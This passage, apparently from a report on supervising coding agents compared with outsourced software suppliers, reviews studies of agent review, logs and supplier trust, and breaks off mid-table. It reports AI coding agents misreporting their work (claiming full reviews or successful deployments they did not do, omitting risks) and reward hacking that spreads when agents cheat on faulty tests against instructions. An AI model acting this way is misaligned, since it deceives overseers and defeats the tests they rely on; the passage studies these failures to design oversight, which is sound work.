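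The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement might have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from diversity. The overlap between the errors that reviewers found is more direct evidence about diversity. When two sessions used the same model, both found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% when they used different models. The same-model records are of uncertain quality. Song excluded one set because most of its text appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and could not verify the others.

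Which model writes the code and which reviews it can matter more than the difference between the models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems and reviewed each other's solutions. The reviewer could rewrite a program but not run it.

| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
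|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but a client would have gotten slightly better results by having Claude write them in the first place, at about $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. The damage GPT-5.5 did also supports Sion and April's rule against letting a checker make repairs, because a reported fault can be tested before anyone changes working code.

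A checker that only accepts or rejects can be unreliable too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models that judged finished changes to real projects were right 53% of the time. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that reviewed short exercises and accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own replacement for the program, so it did not observe how the original behaved.

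Evidence from outside the agents was more useful. The BOBA researchers gave agents chains of 20 requests and checked the work with hidden tests based on the project developers' own tests. When the researchers told an agent that it had failed a request and allowed one repair, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs sometimes broke other things.

A client can test whether a second checker is worth adding by planting known faults. Suppose the insurer plants 100 faults in copies of the claims system, and each of two checkers misses 15. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same 12, the second checker adds only three detections. Because the insurer knows how many faults it planted, it doesn't have to estimate the total from the overlap, as it did with two human readers.

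The seeded faults should resemble those that agents make. Misunderstandings of the specification are the hardest to imitate, because whoever seeds the faults may misread it in the same way as the writing agent and both checkers. A claims handler would be more likely to notice the misreading.

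## Supervising how the work is done

Tests, inspections and independent checkers all examine something that the supplier has written. A client can also supervise how the work is done, for example by requiring the supplier's programmers to read one another's changes and asking to see the records. Clients of offshore suppliers mostly saw what the suppliers chose to show them. An agent's logs contain far more information, but someone still has to interpret them.

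### Results, behaviour and shared norms

*Portfolios of Control Modes and IS Project Management* (Kirsch, 1997) divides control over software projects into formal and informal kinds. Formal control applies to outcomes or behaviour. Informal control relies on a group's norms (clan control) or on people's self-discipline in their work.

The insurer controls outcomes when it pays for a delivery only after the software passes its tests. It controls behaviour when it requires a second programmer to read every change, and checks that this happened. It relies on shared norms when it expects that the supplier's programmers would never consider releasing untested code that handles medical reports, because its own programmers wouldn't.

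Outcome control suits a client who can't observe the supplier's work. But *Organizational control and project performance* cites studies in which relying on it too heavily led people to game the measure and misreport their results. Behaviour control is more demanding for the client. Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, surveyed 96 people on 32 projects and found that the use of behaviour control depended on monitoring combined with the sponsor's own knowledge of systems development. A sponsor learns little from watching a code review if they can't tell whether it is careful or hasty.

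*Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects* (Choudhury and Sabherwal, 2003) examined five outsourced projects. Clients began with fairly simple controls, mostly on outcomes, and often had to add more after performance problems. Clan control appeared in only two of the projects, where shared goals and frequent contact supported it.

If trouble prompts clients to supervise more closely, closely supervised projects will look worse than others even when the supervision helps, which makes it hard to measure whether supervision works. Survey results are also mixed. Srivastava and Teo (2012), in *Contract Performance in Offshore Systems Development*, studied 160 projects by Indian suppliers and found that specific contracts improved quality and cost more when combined with formal control mechanisms. *Achieving Desired Project Outcomes with Control Modes amidst Technical Uncertainty*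 reports that outcome and clan control helped on technically uncertain projects, while behaviour control had no significant effect. Behaviour control prescribes the steps of the work, so it presumably helps most when somebody already knows the right steps.

### Instruments and certificates

Clients combined several ways of supervising suppliers. Staged deliveries let them judge working software every few weeks instead of once at the end. Progress reviews covered what was finished, late or blocked, but their usefulness depended on the supplier's candour. Liaison staff from one organisation worked at the other, where they could explain vague requirements or hear about problems missing from the status report. A shared version history and defect tracker let the client check the work directly.

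A client could also rely on a process certificate, which showed that someone else had checked how the supplier worked. The best known was the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Assessors rated an organisation from level 1, if it improvised on each project, to level 5, if it measured its processes and kept improving them.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products of one large IT firm and found that those built at higher process maturity levels had better quality. The extra procedures took effort, but the firm saved more effort on rework, so total effort and development time fell.

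*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, a later study by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, followed one organisation for twenty years as it rose from level 1 to level 5 while building a single inventory system of 7.7 million lines. They concluded from 7,545 recorded defects that defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels. The benefit was greater for large or complex projects and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete, so using a certified supplier did not remove the need for a good specification.

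Both studies compare levels within one firm, whereas a client choosing among suppliers compares different firms. Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, analysed 37 projects at four level 5 firms. Only the size of the software significantly predicted effort, duration or defects. They concluded that mature processes had reduced the influence of other factors, such as staff ability and schedule pressure. That may be right, but they had no projects from lower levels for comparison, and 37 projects are too few to detect modest effects. Their models predicted effort and duration to within about 12% on average, but defects only to within about 49%, so even a client who hired a top-rated supplier couldn't accurately predict how many defects to expect.

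When a coding agent does the work, the client controls much of the process, including which tests the agent must run, which files it may change and who reads the result. A certificate held by the model's maker would cover little of this.

### Does distance spoil the work?

Many people blamed the failures of offshoring on distance. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* tested that belief on Windows Vista, which a few thousand Microsoft engineers built at sites in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers counted the failures in each of more than 3,000 program files in the six months after release. They classed a file as distributed unless at least 75% of its edits came from one location.

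Distributed files had about 9% more failures. They also had more developers, and once the researchers controlled for that, the difference was negligible in most comparisons. Where a significant difference remained between levels of separation, it was 6% or less, so a file with four failures would have had at most 4.24. Distributed files were no simpler than the rest, which rules out the possibility that managers had sent only easy work abroad. Failures also did not rise steadily with distance. Before the adjustment for team size, files shared between distant buildings on one campus had 16% more failures than files built in a single building, while files shared between continents had only a small increase.

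Controlling for team size could hide some of the harm if working across sites made the teams larger, but the unadjusted difference was small.

Vista contained no outsourced code. Engineers at every site had the same employer, tools, pay scale and release date, and often the same manager. The study therefore measures the effect of distance without the other changes that come with hiring an outside firm, such as conflicting interests and unfamiliar procedures. The researchers had no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project. They also cite earlier work on Vista in which divisions between parts of the organisation predicted failures much better than geography did.

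Microsoft also tried to reduce the effects of distance between its sites. Experienced engineers, most of them originally from India, moved from its headquarters to Hyderabad early in the project. The sites held daily calls and took turns meeting at an inconvenient hour, and each piece of code had one developer clearly in charge of it. The study couldn't establish whether any of this caused the good result.

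*Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance* (Ramasubbu and Balan, 2007) examined 42 projects that a level 5 supplier had split between India and the United States. Its clear finding was that productivity fell as the split became more even. The direct effect on quality, measured by the defects that customers reported before sign-off, was not statistically significant, although people often cite the study as evidence that dispersion lowers quality. Dispersion affected quality only indirectly, because dispersed teams needed more time to reach the same standard. According to the statistical model, more reviewing and testing could cut a 1% loss of productivity to 0.1%.

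That doesn't prove that quality was unharmed. The estimated effect on quality was in the direction of harm, and 42 projects are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Every project also had at least about a tenth of its work done at the second site, so there were no single-site projects for comparison.

In *Outsourcing in Global Software Development*, Looi and Szepan (2026) surveyed 80 customers of outside suppliers. Customers whose suppliers were within five hours' time difference reported better quality and fewer communication problems. These are customers' impressions, but they concern actual outsourcing, where a question sent at the end of one side's day may go unanswered until the next day.

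An agent answers within seconds at any hour, so the problems caused by time zones largely disappear. The gap between organisations remains, because the agent has only the information in the client's instructions and files.

### Logs and reports

The software around an agent records each command and edit as it happens, so the log isn't the agent's own account, but it is long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a set of logs collected by Baumann and colleagues. The median session had 59 actions. If each of the insurer's 400 monthly changes took that many, a month's log would contain 23,600 actions, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 66 hours.

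Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb when reading logs. They also cite user studies in which a display designed to help people find errors in a log raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Most supervisors therefore depend on the agent's final report. In the same sessions, the median report made four claims, which together referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, so the low share matters less than whether the omissions are important and whether the claims are true.

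In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied omissions by pausing agents at four points in each of 37 repair tasks. They drew up 4,799 questions about failures, decisions, risks and progress, then had an AI model answer them from different records.

| Source of the answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
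| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6% |

The full record's advantage is partly due to the questions having been drawn from it. Even so, a gap of about 36 points remained on questions that two AI models had both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. In one task, the agent had noticed that a password change could crash the site for some users when they next visited from another device, but it left this out of its reports.

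False or unsupported claims are common too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the logs and found at least one such claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases that users had challenged, most such claims overstated success, often alongside genuine work. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the previous version. Sorting out a challenged claim took the user 4.3 further messages on average.

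Newer models have the same fault. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

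*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) seems to contradict this, as it found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests generally matched the code. But it measured how similar the description and the edits were in meaning, which a false claim about testing would hardly affect. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also compared texts, found that agents described single commits well but summarised whole pull requests worse than people did.

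Human suppliers also give assurances that turn out to be wrong, and the British bank TSB accepted some without checking them before its failed computer migration in 2018. A client with an agent's log can check far more of the agent's assurances, and some of the checks need no judgment. A short program can list the files that the agent never opened, which is how Smyth and colleagues measured coverage. It can also flag a report that all tests pass when the log contains no test run, a mismatch that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in real sessions.

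Other claims need a reader who understands the work. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 67% of a sample of claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. So AI can now read logs at scale, but a client should test its log reader on cases that people have already judged. Such a checker also tests only what the report contains, so it wouldn't have revealed the password problem.

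### Approving plans, checking milestones and reviewing results

A client can approve an agent's plan before work starts, check the work at milestones, or review only the finished change. No controlled study seems to have compared the three for coding agents, so the evidence for each is indirect.

A plan is short, so a reviewer can quickly check it for misunderstandings. If an agent plans to list only the documents that a policyholder uploaded, a claims handler can object before any code exists. But a reviewer who has approved a plan still knows little about what the agent will do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need human correction later. Forcing an agent to follow its plan could do harm, because some departures are sensible responses to what it finds in the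 code.

The same study gives a reason not to use the plan as a checklist for the report. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the order of steps in the report matched the plan rather than the work. A client who compared the two documents would therefore be reassured by their similarity in the sessions where the log mattered most.

Clients can ask questions at milestones, and a coding agent's supervisor could do the same, asking which attempts had failed, what the agent had not tested and where it had departed from the instructions. Agents answered about 94% of Xu and colleagues' questions correctly. Routine reports can improve as well, as Schmalbach's contracts showed, but when Xu and colleagues had reports rewritten from the full record at the same length, the share of questions readers answered rose by only about eight percentage points. A supervisor can learn more by asking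 the agent directly, but has to think of the questions.

An agent can redo its work with little effort, so a milestone mainly saves the client from reviewing a large change built on a mistake. Reviewing only the result is often enough for a small change that is easy to undo, as long as the client relies more on its own tests and the log than on the agent's report.

A review at the end comes too late for actions that can't be undone. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 of 355,942 actions, or roughly one for every five sessions, matched patterns for irreversible commands, including ones that delete whole folders or overwrite shared history. A client could require approval for each of these without interrupting most of the work, although the patterns would miss other irreversible steps, such as sending letters to policyholders.

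### When agents learn from one another

A client with many agents also has to monitor what the agents see of one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly with GPT-5.6-luna. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the faulty tests only by cheating, and the instructions forbade cheating.

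When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, which the system automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with no cheat to copy, cheating rose from 4 to 30 of 68 agents when one sentence explained that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests.

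Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission to cheat, while the record also shows agents how to do it. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves working code in the record.

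The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

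Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the new problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest program could pass. The results therefore don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A client can't assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

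For the insurer, the main lesson is to control what enters the shared record. In human teams, clan control depends on people who already share good norms. Agents that read one another's accepted code can pick up norms from it, including bad ones. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but sharing warnings with the team before then. It also seems sensible to remove rejected shortcuts from the record and to start new tasks with fresh agents, though Vaid did not test removing shortcuts.

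When a reviewer finds a shortcut, the insurer should check the work of every agent that could have read the code containing it before returning to random sampling, because those agents may have copied the shortcut. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

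## Choosing a supplier and learning to trust it

Reading and testing take so much time that every client eventually accepts some work on trust, which here means a willingness to rely on unchecked work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust more generally as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor them, because one expects that party to do something important. A client that leaves code unread only because its reviewers are busy takes the same risk but may not have that expectation.

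A client can trust a supplier's skill without trusting its intentions, or the reverse. The insurer might think a small firm honest but not skilled enough for the work. Mayer and colleagues add that trust in ability applies only to a particular kind of task. A manager may trust someone to do technical analysis but not to deal with an important customer.

### How suppliers won and lost trust

*The Role of Trust in Outsourced IS Development Projects* (Sabherwal, 1999) studied 18 projects and found that trust and good performance reinforced each other. Some clients had the supplier build a small system first, and early successes made both sides more cooperative. But trust could also make clients careless. One client had worked with its supplier before and set up no formal controls. The supplier later changed the project's staff without telling the client, and problems followed. Another supplier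 noticed how well its client was testing the software and stopped doing its own tests.

A supplier's intentions could change with its prospects of future business. One supplier made several extra changes for a large client while it hoped for more contracts, but its work deteriorated quickly when the next few projects went to competitors. Sabherwal studied 13 of the 18 projects only from the supplier's side, and people may remember a relationship as better or worse than it was because they know how the project ended.

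References helped suppliers win trust before any work began. *Trust in Software Outsourcing Relationships* (Oza, Hall and colleagues, 2006) investigated 18 Indian suppliers and found that references from earlier clients and experience of outsourcing were critical at the start. Transparency, honesty and commitment helped to keep a client's trust, which the suppliers considered very fragile. *An Empirical Evaluation of Client-Vendor Relationships in Indian Software Outsourcing Companies* (Oza, 2006) gives more detail and adds interviews with six clients. Fourteen of the 18 suppliers relied on references, which they chose to suit the prospective client. One explained that a reference from Philips would work best with Sony. A reference chosen this way shows that at least one client was satisfied, but it doesn't show whether the clients the supplier left out were satisfied too.

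Most of the six clients said they maintained trust through a personal relationship with someone at the supplier. As one put it, "it is the person you trust not the company". Another had started with small pieces of work and a few people, then sent more as its confidence grew.

*Exploring the outsourcing relationship in software startups* (Nguyen Duc and Abrahamsson, 2017) describes a similar progression. A Norwegian startup paid a Vietnamese team after each of six milestones and offered the team a place in the company after nine months. Another startup chose suppliers in Greece and Germany partly for their similar culture and time zone. Both projects failed, and the startup moved the work in-house.

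### Six suppliers with excellent ratings

Online marketplaces replaced hand-picked references with ratings from every client. In *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*, Jørgensen tested how well such ratings predict performance by hiring six suppliers to build the same small database system from an 11-page specification. His 2012 request on the marketplace vWorker drew 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660. The six suppliers he chose had relevant experience, good CVs, acceptable plans and average client ratings of at least 9.5 out of 10. All six eventually passed the same acceptance tests.

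| Supplier | Price | Client rating | Hours worked | Lines of code | Errors in acceptance testing (major) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412 | 10.0 | 29 | 2,600 | 20 (4) | Good |
| B | $799 | 9.96 | 84 | 2,900 | 36 (13) | Medium |
| C | $1,250 | 9.90 | 187 | 2,800 | 25 (7) | Medium |
| D | $2,177 | 9.84 | 242 | 5,800 | 30 (7) | Medium |
| E | $5,177 | 10.0 | 527 | 19,000 | 40 (16) | Very poor |
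| F | $5,684 | 9.65 | 474 | 2,400 | 27 (5) | Poor |

Supplier A, the cheapest of the six, was also the best. It spent the least time, made the fewest errors and wrote the most readable code. It estimated that a specified extension would take two hours, while supplier E estimated 54. Yet A and E had the same perfect rating, based on six projects for A and four for E. Jørgensen thought that a client hiring only one of the six would probably have chosen C, which had 124 rated projects and a reasonable price. C needed more than six times as many hours as A.

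The suppliers reported their own hours, and each built the system only once, so the experiment can't separate lasting skill from a good or bad month. It also doesn't justify always choosing the lowest bid. In *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, Jørgensen analysed vWorker's records and found that choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with 9% more failures among equally skilled suppliers. Low bidders may be unusually efficient, but they may also have underestimated the work, and a supplier losing money on a fixed price has a reason to work less carefully.

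In the same records, clients gave the top score of 10 in 72% of projects, even though some of them weren't fully satisfied, which may be why ratings were so uninformative. A supplier's past failures were more useful. Choosing a supplier that had failed on 15% of its earlier projects, instead of 5%, raised the failure rate by a third.

### Rehiring a known supplier

A client's own experience should be better evidence than a stranger's rating. To test this, Jørgensen analysed 8,571 fixed-price projects on vWorker that cost over $1,000 and attracted at least two bidders. A project counted as failed if the client cancelled it after it started or rated the result 3 or lower. By that measure, 38% failed. Rehiring a supplier cut the risk of failure to 46% of what it would otherwise have been, after allowing for price, experience, past failures and past ratings.

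That figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios, not risk ratios. If 46% is an odds ratio, rehiring would lower a 40% chance of failure to about 23%, which is slightly more than half the original risk but still a large improvement.

Some of the improvement probably comes from selection. Clients rarely rehire a supplier that let them down, and a supplier may not bid again for a client that gave vague instructions or argued about payment. The analysis allowed for differences between suppliers but not between clients. According to slides from Simula, the laboratory where Jørgensen works, clients' characteristics were almost as important as suppliers' in predicting which vWorker projects failed. Projects with a rehired supplier may therefore succeed partly because the client is easy to work for.

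### Trial tasks

A client who doesn't already know a supplier can set a trial task, a sample of the real work. On vWorker, some clients paid each invited supplier to write the first piece of the software, then hired the best one to finish it. By 2012, 176 projects had used this method. None of them failed, compared with 14% of other projects, and their average client rating was 9.8, compared with 8.4 for the others.

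Chance can't explain the difference, since a 14% failure rate would have meant about 25 failures, but several kinds of selection could. The service was new, and a client willing to pay several suppliers for a trial is probably more careful than most in other ways. These projects typically attracted only two bidders, while ordinary fixed-price ones attracted about ten. Jørgensen notes that weak suppliers may have stayed away, which would be a real benefit of trials, but that good suppliers may also have been reluctant to compete. A client that disliked every trial might have abandoned the project before it could count as a failure.

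One of Jørgensen's cases involved much larger trials. A telecom company gave two apparently equal suppliers, each with about 20 people, a similar project. One delivered on time and with good quality. The other delivered about 70% of the functions by the deadline, at an estimated 150% of the cost, including the company's own extra work.

Short trials have been less useful. In *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types* (2021), Jørgensen and Grov invited 57 freelancers with good ratings to complete a two-hour task. Thirty-six passed, and 16 of them then carried out a project, half for an hourly rate and half for a fixed price. Their trial scores largely failed to predict how well they did on the project. Hourly payment seems to have lowered costs without improving the software.

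The trial may still have been useful for excluding people who lacked the necessary skills. Those who passed were more alike than those who applied, which makes any remaining differences harder to predict. The sample was also small. Even if the true correlation between trial scores and performance were 0.4, an experiment with 16 projects would detect it only about a third of the time.

A two-hour trial may be too short. Jørgensen recommends at least one or two weeks of work that covers every stage of development, with a specification that forces suppliers to ask questions. Otherwise, a client learns whether a supplier can program but not whether it notices that a request makes no sense. The client also has to make sure that the supplier doesn't use its best developers for the trial and average ones afterwards.

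### Benchmarks as references

A client choosing a coding agent usually starts with public benchmark scores, which resemble a supplier's references because they describe work done for somebody else. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution counts if it passes the project's tests. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence of agents' capability.

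In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

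Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 80.0% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. *RealSWE* (2026) found that rewording benchmark problems to resemble real users' requests could also substantially change measured performance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries, just as vWorker's clients couldn't use ratings between 9.65 and 10 to tell suppliers apart.

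A US export control directive allowed a more direct test when it led to the suspension of Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), which was not statistically significant. Five ordinary model upgrades had no significant benefit either, and developers who upgraded did not merge significantly more changes per week.

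The measure had little room to improve, because developers were already merging about 95% of their changes within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 changes from the suspension study, submitters had merged 95% of the changes themselves, so a merge shows only that the submitter considered the work finished. Fable 5 may have written code that was easier to maintain or had fewer hidden faults, which merges would not show. Hua suggests that developers mostly gave agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a higher benchmark score matters more to a client that wants to delegate harder work.

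A very low score on a public benchmark is a good reason to reject an agent. Among agents that score higher, small differences are a poor basis for choosing and don't justify leaving code unread.

### Trials on the client's own code

Results also vary between projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' changes waited before a project merged or closed them. Differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation, even after allowing for the agent, the change and the visible characteristics of the project. Projects also differed more in how quickly they handled agents' changes than in how quickly they handled people's, and the same was true of rejections. Waiting time doesn't measure quality, but if projects differ this much, an average over thousands of them may not apply to the insurer's.

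The insurer could instead take 30 tasks that its staff finished last year, restore the code to its state before each task, and give each candidate agent the original request. It would run hidden tests on each result and have someone read it. The requests should keep their original wording, and a few should be impossible to complete properly without asking a question.

Such trials suit agents better than human suppliers. Giving several suppliers the same two-week task multiplies the cost, but an agent may finish a task in minutes, so the insurer can run every candidate on every task several times to see how consistent each one is. Most of the effort goes into reading the results.

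Thirty tasks are enough to find large differences but not small ones. Suppose one agent succeeds on 24 and another on 21, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the results are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the better score could easily be luck. Repeating the same tasks shows how much each agent varies from run to run, but the insurer needs more tasks to learn how well the agents do on its work in general. Public benchmarks can measure small differences precisely, but on other people's code.

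A trial also measures an agent's skill better than its conduct. To check conduct, the insurer should read the logs for shortcuts, such as edited tests, and include a task with a faulty test to see whether the agent reports the fault.

### When the worker changes

All of this evidence is useful only if the supplier doing the job is the same one the client tried. Human suppliers sometimes moved staff, as happened to Sabherwal's client. An agent is steadier in one respect, because a fixed model with fixed tools and settings doesn't resign or move to another customer, but the whole agent can be replaced at once.

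Hua's study gives several examples of models being replaced. During the three days when Fable 5 was first available, 82% of its users' changes named it, compared with under 1% during the suspension. Anthropic released eight Opus and Sonnet upgrades between February and September 2026, about one a month. A model can even be replaced during a job. On one benchmark, safety refusals caused Opus 4.8 to take over about a fifth of the runs that Fable 5 had started.

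Performance can also change while the model's name stays the same. From April 16 to 20, 2026, a quality problem in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A client that recorded only the model's name would have found no sign of the problem in its records.

The name is still worth recording. Claude Code adds it to each commit by default, which is how Hua could tell who had used what. The insurer could also record the version of the software around the model, the instructions the model received and any fallback to another model, so that it would know which past results came from the same setup.

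### How developers' trust changes

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of them did not trust the output. They also cite research suggesting that people adjust their trust as they repeatedly check a tool's work, depending on their expertise and the stakes.

People may nevertheless rely on work that they don't trust, or stop checking it. In Russo's data, projects merged 58% of accepted agent changes within six minutes of submission. Some developers had presumably read the code before submission, but six minutes leaves little time for anyone else to read it. Experience with agents doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, it made no detectable difference to how many silent defects people repaired.

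No long-term study seems to have compared developers' trust in agents with the quality of the code they accepted. Until one does, a client has reason to base its level of review on recorded results rather than on its reviewers' growing confidence.

### A rule for relaxing review

Factories have used a suitable rule, called continuous sampling, since the 1940s. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row pass, then check only a random fraction. When they find a bad item, they go back to checking everything. The insurer could adapt this rule as follows.

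1. Sort changes by type of task, and keep a separate record for each type and each configuration of the agent.
2. Read every change of a type until 60 in a row have had no serious flaw.
3. After that, read one in five at random, while still running the automatic tests on all of them.
4. If a serious flaw turns up, in review or in use, check the unread changes of that type and return to step 2.
5. If the model, its software or its standing instructions change, start a new record at step 2.
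6. Never relax review of changes to payments, permissions or personal data.

If readers find no serious flaw in 60 changes, the rule of three puts the share of changes with a serious flaw below about 5%, assuming the readers notice every flaw and future tasks are similar. Of the insurer's 400 monthly changes, the 60 sensitive ones contained six serious flaws and the other 340 contained two. A type of change with the lower flaw rate has about a 70% chance of getting through 60 changes at the first attempt with no serious flaw found. At the higher rate, the chance is about 0.2%, or nearly 5% if readers notice only half of the flaws.

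The number of changes the insurer has to read depends on how often the agent itself changes. The table assumes that no serious flaws interrupt the runs.

| Type of change | Changes a month | Read in the first month with a new model | Read in a month once all eligible types have qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens and forms | 240 | 96 | 48 |
| Wording and documentation | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Management reports | 40 | 40 | 8 |
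| Payments, permissions and personal data | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **400** | **256** | **128** |

For screens and forms, the insurer reads the first 60 changes and a fifth of the remaining 180. Management reports take a month and a half to qualify, so if the model changes every month, the insurer never relaxes its review of them and its total stays at 256. It can avoid some of this review by keeping the old model for routine work, as long as the provider still offers it, while it tries the new one on past tasks. If a provider withdraws a model and later restores it unchanged, the insurer can resume that model's old record.

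Relaxing review to one change in five lets through an average of four flawed changes before readers see one. The average is the same whatever the flaw rate, although at a lower rate it takes longer for that many to go through. If readers notice only half of the flaws they see, an average of nine go through before they catch one. Nine badly aligned forms are tolerable, but nine payment faults probably aren't, so the rule never relaxes review for sensitive changes.

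The random sample also gives some protection against unannounced changes to the agent, but it works slowly. Suppose a problem like the one in Claude Code lasts for five working days and raises the share of flawed screen and form changes to 5%. The insurer would read about 12 of the 60 changes from those days and have only a 46% chance of seeing at least one flawed change. Rerunning a fixed set of past tasks every night, with hidden tests, might reveal the problem sooner and would need no extra reading unless the results got worse.

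The insurer should keep the sampling schedule out of any file the agent can read. A supplier that knew when the client would switch from reading every change to reading a sample could put its best people on the first 60 changes and trainees on the rest. There is no evidence that coding agents do anything similar, but a run of good work under full review can't rule it out.

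## Who pays for defects

When a supplier puts trainees on a job after the client has relaxed its checks, it saves money only if somebody else pays for the trainees' mistakes. Clients therefore tried to write contracts that made the supplier pay for at least some of those mistakes.

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum and pays for any overrun. Under an hourly contract, which the literature calls time and materials, the client pays for every hour, including those spent on corrections. The contract can also let the client hold back part of the price until the software passes its acceptance tests. It can include a warranty, which obliges the supplier to repair for free any defect the client reports within a set period, and a damages clause, which obliges the supplier to compensate the client for losses from a breach of contract, usually up to a cap. A supplier that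 hopes for more work also has a reason to take care, whatever the contract says.

### Dividing the cost of a late defect

Suppose the insurer buys a payments module for $120,000 and discovers six weeks after acceptance that the module has been paying some claims twice. The repair takes 100 hours, which cost the supplier $40 each and would normally be billed at $60. The money the insurer can't recover and the clean-up together come to $30,000.

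| Contract | Effect on the supplier | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no warranty | Gains $2,000 | Loses $36,000 |
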